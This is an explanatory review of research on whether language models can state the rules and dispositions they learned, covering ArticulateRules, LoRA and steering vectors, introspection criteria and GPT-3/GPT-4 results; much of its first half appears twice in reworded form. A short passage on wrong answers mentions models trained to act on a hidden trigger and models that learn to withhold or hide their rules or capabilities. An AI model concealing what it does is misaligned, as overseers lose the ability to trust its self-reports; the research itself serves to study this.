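# Whether language models can state the rules and dispositions they were trained to follow

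## What counts as a model stating its own rule

Developers teach a language model much of its behaviour by training it on many examples of what they want. Its later output follows the pattern in those examples, whether or not anyone wrote the pattern down. Researchers have studied whether the model can then state the pattern when asked. If it can, developers have an easy way to find out what training did to the model. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) points out that if it cannot, there are limits on how far anyone should trust a model's reports about itself.

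Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested the simplest version of the question in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, using a set of labelling tasks they built called ArticulateRules. Each input is a string of five words or digits, and a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", decides whether its label is True or False. Under that rule, "river lizard lamp stone frog" is True and "river ox lamp stone frog" is False. The model reads a few dozen labelled inputs, along with a note that the pattern is very simple, and labels a new one. The experimenters then ask it for the most likely pattern behind the labels.

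Suppose the model labels nearly every list correctly and gives the rule as "the input contains the word 'lizard'". This answer is an articulation, meaning a statement, in words, code or numbers, of a rule the model applies or a way it behaves. It matches the rule the experimenters had in mind, but it is harder to establish whether it also describes what the model does and how the model arrived at it.

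### How a model picks up a rule

A model can acquire the lizard rule by in-context learning, from labelled lists in the prompt, the text it reads before it answers. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the model needs the lists again in the next prompt. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a set of examples. It changes the weights, so the effect remains when the examples are no longer present.

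Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, and many of the experiments use a LoRA adapter instead: a small set of added weights that the experimenters train while the original model stays fixed. The method comes from *LoRA* (2021). In the notation of Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, a layer of the original model multiplies its input x by a matrix W with d rows and k columns, and the adapter adds a correction to W:

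h = (W + (α/r)·BA)x

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α sets the strength of the correction. Training adjusts only A and B, which together contain r(d + k) numbers, compared with dk in W. For a layer with d = k = 4,000 and the smallest possible rank, r = 1, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

A steering vector, which is smaller still, is a fixed direction that an experimenter adds to a model's activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text) to shift its behaviour. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that LoRA adapters often end up working much like steering vectors. On several tasks, the adapter pushed the activations along nearly the same line whatever the text, even on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar.

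Out-of-context reasoning is drawing a conclusion from evidence spread over training examples, none of which is in the prompt. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), for instance, a model fine-tuned only on distances between "City 50337" and known cities could then identify City 50337 as Paris. A model can also draw such conclusions about itself. A model fine-tuned on many choices between a gamble and a safe payment may acquire a disposition, or general tendency, such as preferring risk. Researchers call it behavioural self-awareness if the model can describe that disposition with no examples in the prompt and no description in the training data.

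### Accurate, faithful, and better than an observer's

Saying that a model "stated its own rule" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The least demanding standard is accuracy. An articulation is accurate if it fits the labels the model gives to inputs like those it learned from. Suppose a model learns to label lists by whether they contain "lizard", and all its training lists are in lower case. Then "contains 'lizard', in capitals or not" and "contains 'lizard' in lower case" are equally accurate. If the model is then given a list containing "LIZARD", only one of the two descriptions will match its label. A faithful articulation also matches what the model does on inputs unlike its training examples. Sherburn and colleagues use roughly this standard, requiring an explanation to describe the model's behaviour across a wide range of held-out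 cases, both familiar and unfamiliar.

The strongest claim is that the model uses privileged access to state its rule, meaning a source of information about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself, but other people have to infer it from your face or words.

The lizard case shows how an articulation can be accurate, and even faithful, without privileged access. When Sherburn and colleagues asked for the rule, the labelled lists were still in the prompt, even for the models they had fine-tuned. The experimenters solved the tasks by hand and found that 16 lists, eight of each label, were enough to deduce every rule in the set. A model could therefore state the rule correctly by working out what the lists have in common, as any reader could, without using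 any information about how it does its own labelling.

Researchers disagree about what counts as privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, requires information that behavioural analysis alone cannot reliably recover. Song and colleagues require the model's report to come from a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with equal or less computation. The choice of criterion matters for dispositions. A preference for risk shows in behaviour almost by definition, so an observer can always find it with enough trials. A model's report of it could therefore hardly ever count as privileged under the review's criterion, but it might under Song and colleagues' criterion, where one answer replaces hundreds of test choices. For introspection, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require both privileged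 access and a report that comes from an internal representation about the model's own processing. The evidence on whether models have privileged access is mixed, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

### Something to check the description against

A description can only be right or wrong relative to something, and experimenters have three candidates.

The rule that generated the training data is the easiest standard to obtain. In ArticulateRules, a program writes the lists from a known rule, so grading only requires comparing the model's stated rule with the known one. Sherburn and colleagues used GPT-4 for most of the grading, and it agreed with a human on about 95% of a test set of 78 answers. However, the model may have learned something other than the known rule, so this method could mark a false description of the model as correct or a true one as wrong.

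So careful experiments also measure what the model does, first on held-out inputs of the familiar kind and then on altered ones. ArticulateRules uses 15 kinds of alteration. For example, it swaps "cat" for "gato", misspells "receive", splits "frog" into "fro g", or replaces the list with an instruction to label it True. A model that follows the rule should label all of these as the rule dictates, and the experimenters looked for at least 90% accuracy on kinds of alteration absent from training. Some GPT-3 models labelled ordinary lists perfectly and had been trained on every other kind of alteration, but they passed the 90% mark on only 3 of 10 rules when the new kind was Markdown styling, such as asterisks around a word.

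A disposition that is a matter of degree can be measured as a number. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues in which models learned to choose between products according to randomly drawn weights for features such as price or size. The experimenters used regression to estimate the weights behind the models' actual choices, then compared the models' reports with those estimates. This is fairer than comparing the reports with the weights the experimenters intended, because training rarely instills those exactly.

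The remaining option is to check a stated rule against the model's internals. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to choose safe options, extracted the vector its adapter had learned to add, and looked up which words that vector made more likely. The top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese, Japanese, Kannada and Russian. If such a model describes itself as cautious, the description matches something inside it. But the list also contained "clarinet", and the same technique gave nothing readable for models that had learned a mathematical function or the location of a city. For most of the rules that experimenters have tried, behaviour is still the only practical thing to check against.

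### "Contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'"

No amount of behavioural testing can establish exactly which rule a model is using. Sherburn and colleagues give the example of a model that labels every list correctly. It might be using the rule "contains the word 'lizard'", or it might be using "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word. The two rules disagree only about lists that contain "zyrpluk" but not "lizard". ArticulateRules draws its words from common English and French vocabulary, so no such list ever comes up, and a model using either rule scores 100%. An experimenter who thinks of this rival rule can test for it with one more list, but another rival can always be made by replacing "zyrpluk" with a different invented word. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one hypothesis and more evidence of the same kind would not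 decide between them.

The literal zyrpluk rule is not much cause for worry. Nothing in training would push a model towards it, and the prompt describes the pattern as simple, so a model that had learned the longer rule would still do well to report the shorter one. Sherburn and colleagues aim only for a model that comes as close as is feasible to using the known rule. They also looked for the reverse problem, where a model states an unexpected rule that fits its behaviour. They read 200 of the 480 articulations from the in-context tests and hundreds more from the fine-tuned models, and found no cases.

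The rival descriptions that matter are the less exotic ones. If a model responds to "lizard" and its synonyms, or to "lizard" only when it stands alone as a word, the usual description is wrong on inputs that people might type. This problem is worse for dispositions than for word rules. Suppose an experimenter trains a model to choose a 50% chance of a large sum over a guaranteed smaller one. "Prefers risk" and "picks the larger number" both fit everything the model has done. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs gambles in which the risky option does not have the larger number, or decisions with no numbers in them. A model's stated rule or disposition should be trusted only as far as somebody has checked it on unusual inputs.

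### Right answers with the wrong source

Even a faithful articulation may not come from anything the model learned about itself. It could be a lucky guess, so the control is a guess baseline, an estimate of how often a model that had not learned the rule would give the right description. The baseline is 50% for a choice between two options, and Sherburn and colleagues put it at 0% for free-form answers. Zero is reasonable for a rule about one word among a thousand, but it gives models too much credit when some answers are common guesses. For example, a model asked to define an unknown function may sometimes answer "x + 14" regardless of its training.

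*Connecting the Dots* gives a reason not to rely on the original, untrained model as a baseline: untrained models often refuse to answer, which makes the baseline artificially low and the trained model look better than it is. The experimenters instead tested the trained model, which had learned 19 functions with meaningless labels, and counted how often it gave the definition of one function when the question named another. A model that always answers with one of the 19 definitions, but doesn't know which label each belongs to, will be right 1 time in 19, or about 5%. Random targets also help. In the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, nobody could guess the weights from common sense, and Singh and colleagues report that untrained models' answers bore almost no relation to those weights.

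A model can also get the answer by summarising the prompt, if the prompt contains the training examples or the model's own earlier choices. Song and colleagues compare this to a patient who correctly reports a fever after looking at a thermometer someone has just used on them. In their experiment, models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are, was high or low. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered that it was high, and when asked for a factual one, they answered that it was low, largely regardless of the real setting, because they were judging the sentence. Researchers can control for this by asking for the description in a fresh prompt that contains no examples and none of the model's output.

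The wording of a question can also hint at the answer. Bozoukov and colleagues asked models "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Do you write secure or insecure code?", and in a word game they offered a list of ten words that included the target. Because these questions contain the right word, a model needs only a slight leaning towards it to answer correctly. An experimenter can control for this by fine-tuning one copy of the model towards risk and another towards safety, then asking both the same questions, since the wording can't explain a difference between their answers. A similar check is to ask the same questions after training on a different behaviour. When Bozoukov and colleagues steered a model with a vector learned from insecure code, about one in ten of its answers to the risk questions counted as self-aware, compared with all of them when the vector was learned from risky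 choices.

I would not lean too hard on one-word answers even then.

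## What counts as a model stating its own rule

Developers teach a language model much of what it does by training it on many examples of the behaviour they want. Its later output follows the pattern in those examples, even if nobody wrote the pattern down. Some researchers study whether the model can then state the pattern when asked. If it can, developers have an easy way to find out what training did to it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a model cannot do this, there are limits on how far anyone should trust its reports about itself.

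The simplest tests of whether a model can state its own rule use lists of words. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces ArticulateRules, a set of labelling tasks. Each input is a string of five words or digits, and a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", determines whether its label is True or False. Under that rule, "river lizard lamp stone frog" is True and "river ox lamp stone frog" is False. The model reads a few dozen labelled lists, along with a note that the pattern is very simple, and labels a new one. The experimenters then ask it what pattern most likely explains the labels.

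Suppose the model labels nearly every list correctly and gives its rule as "the input contains the word 'lizard'". This answer is an articulation, meaning a statement, in words, code or numbers, of a rule the model applies or a way it behaves. The answer matches the rule the experimenters had in mind. It is harder to establish how the model arrived at the answer and whether the answer also describes what the model does.

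### How a model picks up a rule

A model can learn the lizard rule by in-context learning, from labelled lists in the prompt, the text it reads before it answers. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the rule doesn't carry over to the next prompt. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a set of examples. It changes the weights, so the effect remains after the examples are gone.

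Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, and many of the experiments use a LoRA adapter instead: a small set of added weights that the experimenters train while the original model stays fixed. The method comes from *LoRA* (2021). In the notation of Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, a layer of the original model multiplies its input x by a matrix W with d rows and k columns, and the adapter adds a correction to W:

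h = (W + (α/r)·BA)x

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α sets the strength of the correction. Training adjusts only A and B, which together contain r(d + k) numbers, while W contains dk. For a layer with d = k = 4,000 and the smallest possible rank, r = 1, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

A steering vector, which is smaller still, is a fixed direction that an experimenter adds to a model's activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text) to shift its behaviour. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that LoRA adapters often become very similar to steering vectors. On several tasks, the adapter pushed the activations along nearly the same line whatever the text, even on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar.

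Out-of-context reasoning, the phenomenon in that paper's title, means drawing a conclusion from evidence spread over training examples, none of which is in the prompt. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a model fine-tuned only on distances between "City 50337" and known cities could afterwards answer that City 50337 is Paris. A model can also draw such conclusions about itself. A model fine-tuned on many choices between a gamble and a safe payment may acquire a disposition, which is a general tendency such as preferring risk. Researchers call it behavioural self-awareness when the model can describe this disposition without examples in the prompt or a description in the training data.

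### Accurate, faithful, and better than an observer's

The claim that a model "stated its own rule" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The least demanding standard is accuracy. An articulation is accurate if it fits the labels the model gives to inputs like those it learned from. Suppose a model learned from lists of words that were all in lower case. The rules "contains 'lizard', in capitals or not" and "contains 'lizard' in lower case" would then be equally accurate, but only one of them could match the model's label for a list containing "LIZARD". A faithful articulation also matches what the model does on inputs unlike its training examples. Sherburn and colleagues use roughly this standard, requiring an explanation to describe the model's behaviour across a wide range of held-out cases, both familiar and unfamiliar.

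The strongest claim is that the model states its rule through privileged access, a source of information about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or words.

The lizard case shows how an articulation can be accurate, and even faithful, without privileged access. When Sherburn and colleagues asked for the rule, the labelled lists were still in the prompt, including for the models they had fine-tuned. They solved the tasks by hand and found that 16 lists, eight of each label, were enough to deduce every rule in the set. A model could therefore work out the correct rule from the lists, as a person could, without using any information about how it does its own labelling.

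Researchers disagree about what counts as privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, requires information that behavioural analysis alone cannot reliably recover. Song and colleagues require that the report come from a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with equal or less computation. The choice of standard matters for dispositions such as a preference for risk. Such a preference shows in behaviour almost by definition, so an observer with enough trials can find it, and a model's report of it could hardly ever count as privileged by the review's standard. It might count by Song and colleagues' standard if one answer replaces hundreds of test choices. For a report to count as introspection, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require both privileged access and that the report come from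 an internal representation about the model's own processing. The evidence on privileged access is mixed, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

### Something to check the description against

The easiest standard to obtain for judging a model's stated rule is the rule that generated the training data. In ArticulateRules, a program writes the lists from a known rule, so grading means comparing the model's statement with that rule. Sherburn and colleagues used GPT-4 for much of the grading, and its verdicts agreed with a human's on about 95% of a test set of 78 answers. But the model may have learned something other than the intended rule, in which case this grading could accept a false description of the model or reject a true one.

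So careful experiments also measure what the model does, first on held-out inputs like those in training and then on altered ones. ArticulateRules has 15 kinds of alteration, which include swapping "cat" for "gato", misspelling "receive", splitting "frog" into "fro g", and replacing the list with an instruction to label it True. A model that follows the rule should label all of these according to the rule, and the experimenters looked for at least 90% accuracy on kinds of alteration that were absent from training. A fine-tuned GPT-3 labelled ordinary lists perfectly under ten rules. But after training on every kind of alteration except Markdown styling (asterisks around a word, for example), it reached 90% on styled lists for only three of the ten.

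A disposition that is a matter of degree can be measured as a number. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues in which models learned to choose between condos, refrigerators or holidays according to randomly drawn weights on five numerical features. The experimenters used regression to estimate the weights behind the models' actual choices, then compared the models' reports with those estimates. This is fairer than comparing the reports with the intended weights, because training does not reproduce those weights exactly.

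Experimenters can also check a model's self-description against its internals. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to choose safe options, extracted the vector its adapter had learned to add, and looked up which words that vector favoured. The top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese, Kannada and Russian. If such a model describes itself as cautious, the vector supports that description. But the list also included unrelated words such as "clarinet", and the same technique gave nothing readable for models that had learned a mathematical function or the location of a city. In cases like those, experimenters can only check the self-description against the model's behaviour.

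### "Contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'"

No amount of behavioural testing can establish exactly which rule a model uses. Sherburn and colleagues give the example of a model that labels every list correctly. It might be using the rule "contains the word 'lizard'" or the rule "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word. The two rules disagree only about lists that contain "zyrpluk" and lack "lizard". ArticulateRules draws its words from common English and French vocabulary, so no such list comes up, and a model using either rule scores 100%. An experimenter who thinks of the second rule can test for it with one more list, but there are endless similar rules with other invented words in place of "zyrpluk". Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis and more evidence of the same kind does not settle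 which is correct.

The literal zyrpluk rule is of little concern because nothing in training would push a model towards it, and Sherburn and colleagues aim only for a model that comes as close as is feasible to using the known rule. They also checked whether models stated unexpected rules that nonetheless fit their behaviour. They read 200 of the 480 articulations from the in-context tests, and hundreds more from the fine-tuned models, and found no such cases.

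Less exotic rival descriptions matter more. A model may respond to synonyms of "lizard" as well as to the word itself, in which case the usual description is wrong on inputs that people might type. Dispositions are more open to rival descriptions than word rules are. Suppose an experimenter trains a model to choose a 50% chance of a large sum over the certainty of a smaller one. Both "prefers risk" and "picks the larger number" fit everything the model has done. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs gambles in which the risky option does not have the larger number, or decisions without numbers.

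### Right answers with the wrong source

Even a faithful articulation may be a lucky guess rather than a result of what the model learned. The control is a guess baseline, an estimate of how often a model that had not learned the rule would give the right description. The baseline is 50% for a choice between two options, and Sherburn and colleagues set it at 0% for free-form answers. Zero is reasonable for a rule about one word among a thousand, but it gives the model too much credit when some answers are common guesses. For example, a model asked to define an unknown function may sometimes answer "x + 14" regardless of its training.

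Asking the original, untrained model the same question gives an unreliable baseline, according to *Connecting the Dots*, because untrained models often refuse to answer, which makes the baseline artificially low. The experimenters instead tested the trained model with the wrong names. It had learned 19 functions, each with its own meaningless label, and they counted how often it gave the definition of one function when asked about another. A model that always answers with one of the 19 definitions, but cannot match definitions to names, will be right 1 time in 19, or about 5%. Random targets also help, because they are hard to guess. In the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, nobody could guess the weights from common sense, and Singh and colleagues report that untrained models' answers bore almost no relation to them.

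A model can also give a correct description by summarising training examples or its own earlier choices when these are in the prompt. Song and colleagues compare this to a sleeper who wakes, reads the thermometer an experimenter has just used on them, and correctly announces a fever. In their experiment, models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their sampling temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, was high or low. Models asked for a "crazy" sentence nearly always answered "high", and those asked for a factual one answered "low", even where the real setting was the opposite, because they were judging the sentence. Experimenters can control for this by asking for the description in a fresh prompt that contains no examples and none of the model's output.

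Hints in the question can also produce a correct answer. Bozoukov and colleagues asked models "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Do you write secure or insecure code?", and in a word game they offered a list of ten words that included the target. Such questions supply the right vocabulary, so a model needs only a slight leaning towards one word to answer correctly. An experimenter can control for the hint by fine-tuning one copy of the model towards risk and another towards safety and asking both the same questions, since the wording can't then explain a difference between their answers. A similar control is to keep the questions the same and change what the model is trained on. When Bozoukov and colleagues steered a model with a vector learned from insecure code, only about one in ten of its answers to the risk questions counted as self-aware, compared with nearly all when the vector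 was learned from risky choices.

One-word answers are weak evidence that a model can state its own rule. If fine-tuning has made words about caution more likely in general, as the vector that Wang and colleagues extracted suggests, "safety" may be the most likely answer even if the model isn't describing its rule. Questions that ask for a number from 0 to 100, or for an account in the model's own words, are harder to answer correctly through such a shift alone.

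### Where wrong answers come from

If a model never learned a rule, its failure to state that rule isn't evidence that it can't describe the rules it did learn. Researchers can avoid this problem by first checking whether the model's labels follow the rule. Sherburn and colleagues asked their fine-tuned GPT-3 to articulate only 10 of the 29 kinds of rule in the set, because the model did not apply the others reliably enough.

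A model may also apply a rule perfectly but be unable to describe it. Sherburn and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that fine-tuning may only add a simple sorting step to the end of the model's computation, which the model cannot put into words. Describing a rule is harder still when the trained behaviour depends on a trigger, meaning a word, topic or cue that must appear in the prompt before the behaviour shows. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when a trigger was present. It did so almost without error on new examples, but it was worse than the original model at reporting that it had a trigger. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites the same weakness.

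Finally, training may have taught the model to withhold its rule. Sherburn and colleagues note in passing that fine-tuning can reward dishonesty, and Bozoukov and colleagues worry that a model able to describe its own behaviour could use that ability to hide what it can do. A model that cannot describe its rule and one that has learned to withhold it may give the same answer. That answer may even be a hallucinated report, which confidently describes a behaviour the model does not have. Researchers can probe further by training the model to state other rules correctly, then testing whether it gets better at stating a rule left out of that training. Improvement would suggest that the model already had the information, but fine-tuning may instead have given it a new mechanism for the task, as Singh and colleagues caution about a related kind of experiment.

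## Word rules and logical concepts learned from labelled examples

Sherburn and colleagues did most of their work on ArticulateRules by June 2023, so their results are dated and describe GPT-3 and GPT-4 as it was then. The experiments are still a good place to start because the rules are simple enough for anyone to check an answer, and because the team tested models both with examples in the prompt alone and after fine-tuning.

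### One rule, three tasks

ArticulateRules contains 29 templates, such as "starts with the word W" and "contains the words W and W′", which become rules when the words are filled in. The easiest templates test for a single feature, such as a digit. Others join two conditions with "and" or "or", and a few depend on the whole list, for example on whether its words are in alphabetical order.

One rule is "repeats the word 'connect'". In the labelling task, the model reads a few dozen labelled lists. "Connect connect except connect connect" is True, while "connect compare evening mind kept" is False because "connect" appears only once. The model then labels a new list, such as "cook fraction winter offer motion", which is False. In the multiple-choice task, it reads similar lists and chooses between the descriptions "repeats the word 'connect'" and "contains the word 'connect' or 'company'".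 The second is wrong because it would make "connect compare evening mind kept" True. In the free-form task, the model has to write the rule itself, without options.

Each prompt for in-context learning contains 64 labelled lists, half of them altered, because ordinary lists can't show, for example, whether capitals matter. When the new list that the model has to label has a particular alteration, such as jumbled letters, none of the labelled examples have that alteration. In the fine-tuning version, each prompt contains 32 ordinary lists, and only the list that the model has to label is altered.

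### Rules picked up from the prompt

Sherburn and colleagues ran the in-context tests on GPT-4 and on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion weights. For each model, they chose the three templates that worked best for labelling ordinary lists and used them in the other tests. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Labelling ordinary lists | Labelling altered lists | Multiple choice | Free-form |
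|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (smallest GPT-3) | 96 | 82 | 51 | 0 |
| Babbage | 92 | 73 | 51 | 0 |
| Curie | 94 | 76 | 44 | 1 |
| GPT-3 (largest) | 99 | 90 | 45 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 72 |

Each free-form figure comes from 96 answers, 32 for each template, so Curie's 1% is one correct answer and GPT-3's 7% is seven. On multiple choice, only GPT-4 did better than a coin toss.

The averages cover only 3 of the 29 templates. It's reasonable to choose rules that a model applies well, since it can't be expected to state a rule it hasn't picked up. But rules that are easy to apply are probably also easy to state, so GPT-4 would probably have scored lower than 72% across the whole set. The 28% failure rate describes GPT-4's answers on three templates, though Sherburn and colleagues conclude more broadly that it "still fails on around 30% of rules". GPT-4 stated the rule correctly every time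 for one of the three, so it averaged about 58% on the other two.

The models are also less comparable than they appear in the table, because each had its own best three templates. Picking the top 3 of 29 templates using a few dozen lists each also favours templates that scored well by luck, especially for weak models. Babbage labelled 92% of ordinary lists correctly but only 73% of altered ones, so it may not have been applying the intended rules. If so, its failure to state them doesn't show whether it could state a rule it did apply. The free-form results are more informative for GPT-4 and the largest GPT-3, which both labelled about 90% or more of the altered lists correctly.

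Those two models applied their rules about equally well, but GPT-4 stated them ten times as often. Sherburn and colleagues treat this as an early sign of self-explanation in GPT-4, but warn that a high score is necessary, not sufficient, for self-explanation. GPT-4 also still had the lists to work from when it stated the rules.

### GPT-3 after fine-tuning

GPT-3 was the largest model the experimenters could fine-tune. Before fine-tuning, it labelled more than 90% of ordinary lists correctly on only 5 of the 29 templates. Rewording the prompt, adding up to 128 examples and prompting it to reason in writing made little difference. Fine-tuning on 300 examples raised this to 20 templates. The experimenters then kept ten templates and trained the model on another 500 examples with altered lists. On each of the ten, it labelled at least 96% of ordinary lists and at least 92% of altered lists correctly.

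The model had seen these kinds of altered lists in training. As a harder test, the experimenters trained versions of the model with one kind of alteration left out. The model still passed the 90% mark on all ten templates when they left out lists replaced by an instruction, but on only six when they left out words split by spaces, and three when they left out Markdown styling. The ten rules therefore describe the model's behaviour closely but not completely.

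The fine-tuned GPT-3 got no rules right in 200 attempts to write them in its own words, so its true success rate is probably below 2%.

The multiple-choice results were mixed. Sherburn and colleagues' detailed results show above-chance scores on six templates, which matches the body of their paper, although they give the number as five in their introduction. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after they trained the model on correct answers to each kind of question. It omits the "before" figures for free-form questions, which were all zero.

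| Template | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Free-form, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains W and W′ | 84 | 95 | 0 |
| Contains W and W′ in sorted order | 81 | 50 | 40 |
| Contains W at least k times | 77 | 97 | 0 |
| Contains W and a digit | 68 | 76 | 15 |
| Repeats W and contains W′ | 65 | 86 | 0 |
| Contains W | 60 | 95 | 5 |
| Ends with W | 44 | 57 | 0 |
| Starts with W | 32 | 74 | 0 |
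| Does not contain W | 17 | 92 | 0 |
| Does not start with W | 8 | 73 | 0 |

Before the extra training, the model chose the wrong description 92% of the time for "does not start with W", far more often than it would have by guessing, so something other than the rule must have influenced its choice. Sherburn and colleagues suggest that a model may pick whichever description most resembles the lists. This would produce right answers on some templates and wrong ones on others. The ten scores average 54%, so the six above chance are weak evidence that the model could recognise its own rules.

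Training on correct answers raised the multiple-choice average to 79%. The experimenters tested the model on templates they had left out of that training, leaving out two at a time so that it couldn't find the answer by elimination. Free-form answers improved much less. After training on explanations of nine templates, the model still scored 0% on the tenth in seven cases out of ten. Its 5% score for "contains W" comes from one correct answer in 20, which could be a grading error.

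The two kinds of training also helped with different templates. The best free-form score, 40%, was for two words in sorted order, the only template on which multiple-choice training made the model worse. If both kinds of training had helped the model use the same information about its rule, their effects should have been more similar.

Many of the wrong answers named the right word but gave the wrong rule for it. For "contains the word 'broke'", the model answered that "broke" is in position 4 and is not capitalised. For "ends with 'sharp'", it answered that the input contains "sharp" and a noun. For a rule that excluded "suffix", it gave one that required "suffix". The key word is easy to find in the prompt because it appears repeatedly in lists with one of the two labels. The model had much more trouble stating how that word determined the label.

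Sherburn and colleagues tried to improve the free-form answers on "contains W", probably the easiest template. When they used GPT-4 to vary the wording of the training explanations, the score rose from one correct answer in 20 to three in 20. Adding written reasoning to the prompts did not raise the score from one.

### A lack of self-knowledge, or a weak explainer?

GPT-3 may have failed because it lacked self-knowledge, meaning that whatever produced its labels was unavailable when it answered questions about them. Or it may have been bad at explaining patterns in general, including its own.

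The in-context results support the second explanation. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3 stated only 7% of its best rules correctly, even with 64 labelled lists in its prompt. A model that can't put such patterns into words will fail the free-form test however much information it has about itself.

The multiple-choice failures are harder to attribute to poor explaining, because the model only had to choose between two finished sentences. It labelled lists almost perfectly, so it must somehow have distinguished lists that start with a word from lists that merely contain it, yet it often chose the wrong description. This would be expected if the process that produced its labels did not influence its answers about them. But GPT-3 was a base model, trained to continue text rather than to answer questions, and the unfamiliar format may explain part of the failure. Its large improvement after 500 training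 examples supports this explanation, although that training may also have taught it to compare descriptions with lists, which requires no self-knowledge.

Fine-tuning taught GPT-3 to pick up whatever rule the lists in its prompt followed, rather than one fixed rule such as "contains 'lizard'". Each rule came from the lists in the prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether GPT-3 could state a rule stored in its weights. A different experiment could fine-tune a model on one rule, show it lists that follow another, and compare how well it describes each. If it did no better on the rule it was trained on, that would suggest that it had no special information about itself.

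Sherburn and colleagues accept that GPT-4 did better partly because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, but argue that this can't be the whole reason because GPT-3 still did badly after training on explanations. This argument is weak. GPT-3 was trained on 500 examples covering nine templates, which is far narrower than general training in following instructions, and Sherburn and colleagues list the lack of variety as a limitation. GPT-3's failure is better evidence that an old base model was bad at explaining patterns than that language models can't describe their own rules.

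### Secret rules about coloured shapes

GPT-4 also did well in a test with more complicated rules. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) adapted a task that Piantadosi and colleagues had given to people in 2016. The people in that study saw small sets of shapes and had to work out what an invented adjective such as "wudsy" meant, learning after each set which objects were wudsy. The word might mean "blue", "blue or small, but not both", or "the only medium-sized object in its set".

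To test language models, Loo and colleagues replaced the pictures with descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle" and asked which objects followed a secret rule. They used 112 rules, each with 25 sets of one to five objects. Of these rules, 34 can be stated using words like "and", "or" and "not". The other 78 also need quantifiers, such as "some" and "every", because an object's label depends on the other objects in its set.

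The ten models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, three versions of Llama 2, two of Gemma and two of GPT-2. Loo and colleagues measured what the models had learned by their accuracy on the last quarter of the objects for each rule. On the 34 simpler rules, GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of these objects correctly, compared with 93.2% for people. On rules with quantifiers, it labelled 73.7% correctly, compared with 79.2% for people. The larger Gemma model did about as well as people on both kinds of rule.

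The next experiment tested only GPT-4 and asked it for the rule as well as the labels. Before labelling each new set, GPT-4 wrote its best current description of the rule. Loo and colleagues turned these descriptions into computer code to check which labels each one implied. GPT-3.5 drafted the code, and the experimenters corrected it by hand for all 34 simpler rules and for a random sample of 16 rules with quantifiers.

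GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time on the simpler rules and 95.5% in the sample with quantifiers. But its stated rules were often wrong. By the last set, it had found 15 of the 34 simpler rules (44%), or equivalents, and none of the 78 with quantifiers. A statistical program that searched through combinations of logical operators found 82% of the simpler rules and 23% of those with quantifiers.

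Some of the correct answers were needlessly long. For "circle or blue", GPT-4 gave "blue or (yellow or green circle)", which picks out the same objects. Its wrong answers varied widely in accuracy. For "the unique object that is a blue circle", it answered "small blue circle", which fitted 98% of the labels it had seen. For "same colour as another object", it listed large circles, medium triangles and small circles that weren't green, a description that fitted only 39% of the labels.

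GPT-4 never used a quantifier in its final description of a rule, although the instructions said that the rule might depend on the other objects in the group. Instead, it combined features of objects that had been labelled True. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may do something similar, because they don't expect a labelling task to involve rules with quantifiers. They also think that GPT-4 might have used quantifiers more if the prompt had listed some.

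Whether a model's statement counts as correct can depend on whether an experimenter compares it with the real rule or with the model's own labels. GPT-4's statements about the quantifier rules were all wrong about the real rule, but nearly all of them correctly described how GPT-4 had labelled the examples. The fine-tuned GPT-3, by contrast, followed the real rule in its labels but not in its statements. Statements that fitted a model's behaviour but not the intended rule were common in this harder task, though they never appeared in ArticulateRules.

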